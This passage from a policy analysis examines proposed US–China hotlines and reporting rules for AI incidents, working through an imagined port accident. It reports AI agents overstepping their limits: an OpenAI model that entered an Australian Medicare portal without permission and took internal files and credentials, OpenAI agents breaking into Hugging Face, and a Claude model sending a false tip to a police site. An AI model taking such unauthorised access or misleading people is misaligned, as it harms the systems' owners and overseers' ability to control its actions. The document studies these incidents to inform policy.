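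It also helps to keep the talks separate from the wider economic contest, as Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. American officials did leave chip export controls out of the alert system they offered Beijing in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Beijing has a similar worry. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese state-media account warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, favours mutual exchange about safety incidents but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. A voluntary channel with the same terms for both sides meets Cai's objection fairly well, but it does not stop a negotiator who sees an opportunity to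 bargain.

### A dialogue modelled on the maritime talks

In September 2026 Elmgren and a co-author, Sarah Godek, proposed something larger for IAPS, a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own AI rules.
3. Establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
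4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two governments would set up in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and civilian and military cyber security officials. For military AI in the physical world, such as the drone boat, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing channels, including the defence telephone link and the maritime consultations of 1998.

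The two IAPS designs differ most on the role of the military. The notification channel excludes military institutions, while the dialogue includes military cyber officials in its subgroups and refers matters involving drones and ships to the defence channels. The designs could still be combined. Elmgren worked on both, and the dialogue could easily include the notification channel, since one of its functions is to write notification procedures.

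If China suspected that the port accident was an attack, its officers might already be preparing a response, and a notice sent to the foreign ministry would have to be passed to the Central Military Commission before it could restrain them. A cyber officer who had sat in a subgroup with Americans would at least recognise the notice. But China has repeatedly suspended contact between Chinese and American officers, and it might suspend the subgroup too.

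Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University goes further than IAPS and proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is the most useful because a government can truthfully send it within minutes.

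Jiang also warns that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, in which case a call could only limit what came next. A companion proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings would apply earlier, by letting only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government had publicly endorsed either idea when Baptista and Chen wrote.

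#### What the maritime record suggests

IAPS argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in it. The maritime consultations are a fair example. They have lasted since 1998, but were interrupted when relations were at their worst. The working group did not meet between December 2021 and the Honolulu talks of 2024, a gap that VOV World also reports. Unlike a group that writes definitions, a notification procedure can't stop for two years, so the two governments would do well to agree to keep it running when they suspend the meetings.

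Agreeing on definitions may be hard. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. Jiang has a similar concern that both countries could endorse "meaningful human control" while allowing their machines quite different degrees of freedom. For a notification channel, a rough definition with ten agreed examples might be enough, since an unnecessary notice does little harm.

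Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for the official talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China. They gave only nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive discussion. The other six, from unofficial talks and AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the percentages mean little. The difference in optimism is more interesting, because most designs for an AI channel come from people like those in the second group.

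### Red phones in Washington

The plans that reached American politics in the autumn of 2026 are simpler. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, put an "AI red phone" first among five things it wanted from the September talks. The two governments would use it to share urgent safety concerns in real time. That is a looser trigger than an incident, since a developer can have urgent concerns about a model before it causes one. The other four items deal mostly with slowing AI development and publishing safety research. The think tank also wanted the American delegation to open with a technical briefing on an OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, another AI company, and then take questions. This has some appeal as a first exercise in sharing information, because the incident was already public and the briefing would reveal little that was still secret.

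On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that covers technology, published a plan that calls for a secure channel between the United States and China, modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. As IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes it, the two countries would use the channel if a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either one's security. The rest of the plan would impose safety standards and independent audits on US developers. Cantwell had earlier joined 16 colleagues in urging Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails for advanced AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

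By then the two governments had announced their own channel. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure without enforcement or verification.

Some proposals focus more on the people around a hotline than on the hotline itself. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings discusses, suggests a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would also define red lines. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends diplomatic back channels and expert networks that would work like Cold War red phones. It adds that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, so governments will know little in a crisis unless companies tell them. Washington's idea before the September talks was to ask American and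 Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The Center for American Progress thought this was too weak.

| Proposal | What triggers a message | Host | Speed | Routine use | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl, 2024 | A military or civilian AI accident; possibly large training runs | A new line or the existing ones | Minutes, in one of his examples | A shared culture of using hotlines | No set role |
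| Elmgren and Koh, mid-2026 | A discrete incident that needs an urgent, large-scale response | State Department with CAISI; foreign ministry with CAC | Faster than cables and existing hotlines | Regular exchanges outside emergencies | Reach the channel through CAISI |
| IAPS dialogue, September 2026 | For the dialogue to define | Coordinating group and subgroups, with military cyber officials | For the dialogue to settle | Routine sharing of information | Seats in the subgroups |
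| Jiang, September 2026 | An unusual operation by an AI system | The two militaries | Before the other side treats the event as deliberate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | An urgent safety concern | Not stated | Real time | A separate working group | Seats in the working group |
| Cantwell, October 2026 | A serious incident that threatens either country's security | Not stated | "Rapidly" | Not stated | Safety standards at home, apart from the channel |

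### Text, receipts and unanswered calls

Ruhl and Cantwell both look to the Washington–Moscow hotline, which began in 1963 as a text link, although the term "red phone" suggests a voice line. Text suits AI incidents because a useful notice is full of network addresses and times to the second, which are hard to dictate through an interpreter. A duty officer can also forward a text without summarising it, so engineers on the receiving side can read what the sending engineers wrote. Voice is better for follow-up questions, which take ten seconds to ask aloud but might take an hour to draft and translate. It would be sensible to send the text first and let the two sides agree on a call once both have it.

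Text also allows states to separate receipt from reply. The officer who gets a notice confirms only that a person has read it. Leaders on each side approve this rule once, before any crisis, so that the officer doesn't need permission during an incident. Such a confirmation requires even less than the holding reply in the UN directory's procedure. It should come from a person, who could perhaps type back a code from the middle of the notice, because an automatic confirmation shows only that a server is running.

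A receipt is most useful when the sender is providing information. In the port case, Beijing can use the addresses in an American notice without sending a substantive reply, and once Washington has a receipt, it no longer has to wonder whether to try the embassy as well. A receipt helps much less when the sender is asking a question. If Beijing asks whether more attacks are coming and Washington confirms only that the message arrived, Beijing still has no answer and may well be more nervous than before.

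An obvious objection to all these plans is that China will ignore a new line, as it has ignored others. China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" for this reason, and Kimmel thinks the balloon episode could foreshadow how a hotline would fare in a politically sensitive AI incident. Ruhl sees the ignored calls as a reason to work harder on building a shared habit of using such lines. The Center for American Progress concedes that the record is mixed but thinks a hotline could still be a critical link.

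Elmgren and Koh propose routine use as the remedy, to keep the channel "operationally warm". In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

Routine use would show that the equipment works and that the staff know the subject. The test calls to Beijing showed that the harder problem is permission to respond. A receipt rule addresses that directly, but only for the act of confirming receipt. It would not have changed the balloon case, in which Beijing received the request and refused it. But it would make silence easier to interpret. If officers in Beijing have confirmed every notice within ten minutes for two years and then miss one, either the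 line is down or someone has told them not to respond.

### The port case, hour by hour

Suppose the two governments had adopted Elmgren and Koh's channel, with a text link and a receipt rule added. The times are invented and given in Beijing time. When the terminal stops at 2 a.m., it is 2 p.m. in Washington.

- 2:00. The terminal stops. Engineers find intruders who came from American addresses.
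- 3:00. The port tells the CAC. The CAC could now send a notice of its own with the addresses, and Washington would learn of the incident hours early. It holds back, because the notice would show how much Chinese engineers can see.
- 4:30. A manager in Texas notices that the agents have spent the afternoon inside a port's maintenance account and shuts them down.
- 6:00. After an hour and a half with its lawyers, the company calls the developer of the AI model behind the agents. The developer calls CAISI.
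- 6:30. CAISI checks the addresses. The State Department asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies whether any of them was operating in the port.
- 7:15. The State Department sends a first notice.
- 7:22. The duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt and passes the notice to the CAC.
- 8:00. The CAC compares the notice with the port's logs. The addresses match, and the activity did stop at 4:30.
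- 9:00. A second notice arrives on time, with the company's record of what the agents did.

Most of the delay comes before anybody uses the channel. More than two hours pass before the company notices, and then its lawyers take another hour and a half. Going through the developer is also realistic, because CAISI has agreements with the companies that build the most advanced models, while a freight company only uses such a model and may never have heard of CAISI. If companies have no duty to report such accidents, the call at 6:00 depends on the judgment of a few people in Texas.

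The State Department also can't wait until it knows everything. An intelligence agency may take all day to confirm that it had nothing to do with the port, so the first notice has to be honest about what is still open. It might read like this:

> This is AI incident notice 1, sent at 07:15 Beijing time. AI agents belonging to a private freight company in Texas entered your container terminal's computer systems at about 01:40 today. They used a maintenance account and changed the crane records. The company shut the agents down at 04:30. The agents connected from the four addresses below, which you can check against the terminal's logs. We suggest closing the maintenance account and restoring the crane records from a copy older than 01:40. The company says it did not tell the agents to enter the terminal. We have found no US government involvement so far and are still checking. We do not yet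 know why the agents did this. We will write again by 09:00 Beijing time, whether or not we know more. Please confirm receipt. You do not need to reply beyond that.

Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing schemes for a standard template, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is another source. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report under that code covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective steps and the root cause. Developers have between 2 and 15 days to file it, depending on how serious the incident is. Five hours after a port has stopped operating, US officials could fill in perhaps half of those fields, and a template that required a root cause would delay the notice.

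An attacker could send the same words. An official involved in US–China Track 2 talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that the other side would normally assume an incident was intentional, and that proving an accident takes immense work beforehand on safety standards and on making the technology transparent. The sample notice partly avoids this problem because it is useful even to a reader who doesn't believe it. Beijing can close the account and restore the records whatever it thinks of Washington's motives, and if the advice works, that is some evidence of good faith. An attacker who sent a false notice of this kind would also lose a working way into the port.

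The attacker might still sacrifice one intrusion to distract from another, so Beijing should keep searching its other ports after reading the notice. Washington would be unwise to ask it to stand down.

A channel that works this well might also make people careless. Freeman and McFarland's argument about seatbelts for speeders applies to AI as well, since the promise of a quick explanation could encourage riskier systems. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many more accidents result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American and Chinese systems cause 10 serious cross-border accidents a year and 2% of them lead to retaliation, or 0.2 retaliations a year. If the channel cut that share to 1%, accidents would have to double to 20 a year to cancel the benefit.

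A new State Department text link is very unlikely to make freight companies have twice as many accidents. They already want to avoid paying for a stopped port, and most would not know that the link existed. Armed forces know about their hotlines, and an admiral could rely on one when deciding to send drone boats closer to a rival's coast. The objection is therefore more serious for Jiang's military hotline, and for the defence channels that IAPS wants to adapt, than for a civilian one. The reviews that IAPS proposes after each incident might restrain such an admiral a little, because a third accident of the same kind would be hard to explain.

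## How governments learned of AI accidents, 2025–2026

In the imagined port accident, the freight company took two and a half hours to notice what its agents were doing, and a US official learned of it about two hours after that. The real accidents of 2026 took far longer to discover and report. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, the company took almost two months to notice and another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. A hotline could not have shortened either delay, because a government can warn another only about what its own companies have noticed and reported. Lawmakers have begun to require such reports, but the deadlines for AI developers are mostly days long and start only when a company discovers the incident.

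### Three months to reach the prime minister's office

The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. Gibson (2026) relays the company's account in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It struggled to find the figures, entered the Medicare statistics service without permission and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

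Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on Australian press reports, adds the contacts with OpenAI and the signals directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency.

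| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the signals directorate | 88 |
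| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

(The often-quoted figure of 84 days before OpenAI's email counts from 18 June, which was still the date in California.)

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, and it did not write to anyone for another 29. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could have saved at most the last nine days, and only if OpenAI had gone to Washington, but it wrote directly to the agency.

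OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI instead emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it over a period that included a weekend, much as it would handle a tip from a hobbyist.

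OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written.

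The first notice to Services Australia was inaccurate despite the delay. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but the statement that Gibson relays, from less than three weeks later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early warning with the same mistake would have been more useful, because the agency could have changed its passwords in August as a precaution.

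The later statement also named three other Australian bodies whose systems OpenAI's models had used: a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and a national health statistics institute. Not all of these were breaches; the national institute's material, for instance, seems to have been public already.

### The search that found it

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company reviewed older activity after that incident, which is how it found the Medicare breach from June. Without the July incident, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

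OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. Information Age describes its review as covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using AI models on about 7,000 dedicated processors to read the records.

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting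 the incident "unacceptable".

Three days before that publication, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. The two statements are compatible, since Orr was speaking only about Australia. But the reliability of such an assurance depends on how thorough the search was. If Beijing asked Washington whether any American AI agent had entered a Chinese port's computer systems, Washington could honestly answer "no" only in the sense that no company had found a case so far.

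These delays run to weeks and months, while the US–China procedure for the defence telephone link allows 24 hours for a reply and aims for a conversation within 48 hours. A fast line is still useful when an accident does visible damage. The Medicare breach and the false police tip did no visible damage, so nobody was looking for a culprit. If an accident stopped a port, the port's engineers would have network addresses and times within an hour, and a developer who received them could search one evening's records instead of billions of runs. Washington may then learn of the accident most quickly through a question from the victim's government, but only if someone in Washington can pass the question to the right company at night.

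### What companies have to report

The best-known rules on AI incidents apply to developers of the most capable models, while older cyber rules apply to the organisations that suffer an incident. The table gives each rule as adopted.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, in force from January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
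| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
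| US federal law on cyber incidents (CIRCIA), 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure in the United States | 72 hours, once the government has issued a final rule | The federal cyber security agency, CISA |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures, in force from November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most others | Sector regulators and police; provincial internet regulators |

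Several of these rules were open to change. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot itself cancel a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the duty in the table applies to general-purpose models and has a separate timetable.

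The freight company would have no duty under SB 53, because it uses a model but did not develop one. The developer would have a duty only if the accident met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. A terminal that stops for a night probably doesn't meet the definition, and neither does the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt, though both could worry a foreign government.

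Even a reportable incident would go first to California's emergency office, which may pass reports to the federal government. A report that reached that office on the fifteenth day and then had to go through the State Department would reach Beijing too late to help in a crisis.

China's reporting measures are much faster than the American rules because they are designed to alert Beijing to trouble on networks in China. If an American company's AI agents stopped a Chinese port, Chinese officials could learn of the stoppage within about an hour, but the American rules might never require anyone to tell Washington. For a while, Beijing would know a good deal about what it suspected was an attack, while Washington, which could explain it, would know nothing. If a Chinese company's agents stopped a Los Angeles terminal, Beijing might be equally ignorant, since the measures cover incidents on networks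 in China. China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 also covers AI security incidents, but it is a general framework for government bodies and sets no specific reporting deadline for AI developers.

### From an ally to a rival

Australia is a close ally of the United States, and its reaction was mild for a crisis. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). He later described the direct effects as minor. The government ordered a review and announced plans for a law. There is no sign that anyone in the Australian government suspected the United States government of sending the agent.

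A similar accident between rival states could be harder to handle than the Australian case, which was easy for two reasons. The agent had finished weeks before anyone in Canberra heard of it, so no official had to decide in a hurry whether more was coming. The explanation also came from OpenAI, which the Australians had no strong reason to doubt. If a Chinese agency had received the same email, its officials might have wondered whether OpenAI was covering for an intelligence service, particularly because the email came 83 days late and was wrong about the credentials.

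A delay like the one inside the Australian government would probably also occur in China or the United States. An email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, even though the politics were friendly. The officials who first handled it were technicians checking a flaw, and they confirmed the problem before telling their superiors, as technicians usually do. Chinese or American technicians would plausibly do the same. A named point of contact for AI incidents would help reduce the delay, whatever the relations between the two countries.

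OpenAI has reasons to stay on good terms with Australia, and it sent Kwon there to apologise. A company with no customers in China would have less to gain by admitting an accident to Beijing and might worry about how Washington would react. If it told anyone, it would probably call its lawyers and then the US government. A channel between governments is therefore more important between rivals than between allies, because the direct contact that OpenAI eventually made with Australia may not happen between a company and a rival government.

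The tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. Between allies, that would be embarrassing, but a rival government that first learned of such an intrusion from a company's blog post would face public anger before hearing from the US government, and would find it harder to accept an innocent explanation.

### Proposals for national incident regimes

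A year before the Medicare breach, Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, set out a system of compulsory reporting for the United States. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The system has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a highly capable model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose a threat to national security.
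2. **Rapid response.** Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can coordinate emergency measures to contain the harm.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can require every relevant developer to improve its security.

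Ortega borrows the elements from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, reasoning that the worst accidents in all these fields could quickly kill thousands of people. Those rules also cover near misses, so the definition of an incident doesn't depend on harm.

This definition is the most useful part of the proposal for a hotline. If OpenAI had written a case claiming that its model would not enter government systems on its own initiative, the Medicare breach would have been reportable because it weakened that claim, even though it harmed no patient. With a discovery date of 12 August, the report would have been due on 13 August, four weeks before the email. SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

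But the proposal currently covers only models released to the public, and the Medicare model was internal. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The 2026 incidents strongly support doing so, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents misbehaved during training, evaluation or internal work.

The proposal also would not shorten the longest delay, because the 24 hours begin at discovery and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach. The deadline may even make companies less willing to search for breaches, since it does not apply to those they have not found. Requiring companies to monitor agents as they run, or to check the records every week, would speed up the first step of a warning more than cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24. Ortega does suggest that customers and firms building on a model, which would include the freight company,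 might also need a way to report incidents.

Australia was already considering a reporting duty when the breach became public. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, by the newsletter writer cmwlsn (2026), described proposed national rules that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach roughly a day later. Another part of the government had already received a report of such an incident while the rules were being considered.

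In its *Terms of Reference* for the official review that followed, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for advice on what companies should report, at what threshold and by what pathway. It also mentioned Australia's work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents. These standards would make it easier for one government to forward a company's report to another without rewriting it.

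The Australian government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but kept the report secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which is for ministers to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" tell the government about cyber incidents. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, and as of December 2026 it had not set a reporting deadline in hours or days. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

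### The case against reporting early

Kwon's original reason for waiting was reasonable. A company that reports every odd event within a day will often be wrong, and officials who receive many false alarms may stop reading them carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers flag 500 ambiguous events a year, of which five matter to China. If Washington forwarded all of them, Beijing would get more than one notice a day, 99% of them irrelevant, and its duty officer would learn to ignore the channel.

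This is a better argument against forwarding every report abroad than against early reporting at home. A national agency could accept hundreds of rough reports and pass on the few that involve foreign systems. It would need to receive the reports early enough to sort them, and it would need staff who can tell a broken script from an AI agent that has gained access to someone's cranes. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find such people.

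Legal exposure is the harder problem. Australia's eighth recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because fines are too small to hurt firms this rich. With such an offence, an early notice written before a company's lawyers knew what had happened could become evidence against the company. The prospect of prosecution might make developers more careful with their agents, but it would also give them a reason to delay disclosure and reveal as little as possible.

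The fourth recommendation tries to address this by protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The protections are modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident. The two recommendations could work together if the law punished companies for causing harm and for failing to report it, but barred the use of their reports as evidence in court. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach, so nobody has yet tested how a company behaves when reporting an incident carries a real risk of prosecution.

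Washington could promise the freight company that American prosecutors would not use its report, but it could not promise the same for Chinese prosecutors. If the company expects Washington to send its name and records to Beijing, it may hesitate to call. The US government could reduce that fear by leaving the company's name out of the first notice and including the addresses and times Beijing needs to protect its port that night. The two governments can argue about who pays after the port is working again.

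## The US–China AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Even if the freight company had reported its accident at once, US officials would still have needed a way to tell Beijing. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments each announced, in a single sentence, a communication channel for AI incidents. By early December neither had published a procedure for it, and there was no public sign that it had opened. Most other information comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks and has described the talks' purpose differently from month to month.

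### From Mythos to the Washington summit

Worry about powerful new models probably helped restart the talks. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a limited release in the spring. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* links to an earlier article on whether Mythos was reviving the dialogue on AI safety.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent told CNBC there that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (Domino Theory, *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*). He described a protocol on best practices that would keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo talks about developing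 AI and improving its governance but doesn't mention non-state actors or accidents.

The two sides then took four months to meet. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Bessent would lead an American delegation in September, but that the governments had not settled the dates, participants or agenda.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs Chinese economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in two months (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent also disclosed that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

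Chinese officials were less forthcoming. The commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports no statement from the ministry about an alert system.

Trump received Xi at the White House the same day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Xi told him the two countries could continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". On 25 September Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the channel. Their description is arguably still accurate, because the two governments published separate lists of results, neither of which is a signed agreement.

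### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11.30 p.m. in Washington on 25 September. Xinhua published a short bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), about six hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing. Within the hour, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released an official English list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the list's eight points, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

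| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
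| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The two sides "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

In the American text, the two countries had already set up the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they had agreed to do so. The difference probably matters little, because both texts mention a "next exchange", which implies that the New York talks were the first. Neither government counted the 2024 Geneva meeting as part of the new series.

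The wording on the channel is almost identical in the two texts. The governments had only agreed to establish it, so headlines about a new hotline were premature.

The two dates given for the next exchange are compatible, but the Chinese wording allows only November. "By November" would also have allowed a meeting in October, or could even mean a deadline of 31 October.

"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Many researchers use it only for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the accident involving the freight company's booking agents would not qualify, and neither would any other AI accident so far. American officials clearly don't intend the narrower meaning, since they have used the term for today's models. But an official looking for a reason to stay silent could invoke it. The two governments could easily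 prevent this by putting the same definition in both texts.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to change the name. It is doubtful that Xi did, because the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

The foreign ministry's list ends with a separate paragraph on the armed forces, who agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. The paragraph doesn't mention AI. If the memorandum doesn't cover AI either, a drone accident at sea could fall outside both arrangements, or officials could send conflicting messages through the two.

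### What the governments have disclosed

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both points were still unclear in early December.

| Feature | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent has spoken of threats to national security and of "serious" incidents | Any definition, threshold or list of examples |
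| Host agencies | The Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York | Which offices would send and receive notices |
| Staffing | Nothing | Hours, languages and technical expertise |
| Response time | Nothing | Any deadline for confirming receipt or replying |
| Form of message | The channel is to be bilateral and direct | Text, voice or both; any template |
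| Companies | No role announced | Whether developers must report to the channel's hosts or answer their questions |
| Armed forces | A separate memorandum, not yet concluded | Whether military officers would see AI notices |

The most important gap concerns which incidents should trigger use of the channel. In September Bessent described incidents that could threaten national security, but did not specify whose. A stopped Chinese port threatens Chinese security far more than American security. If US officials judge the accident by its danger to the United States, they might decide that it doesn't qualify, even though Beijing urgently needs the information. A better test would be whether the recipient might mistake the event for an attack.

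A trigger based on national security could also be applied too broadly. A Chinese scholar, as summarised by aisafetychina, supports mechanisms for incident reporting and early warning but warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. If every notice counted as a security matter, companies might not report incidents for fear that a single report would bring export restrictions.

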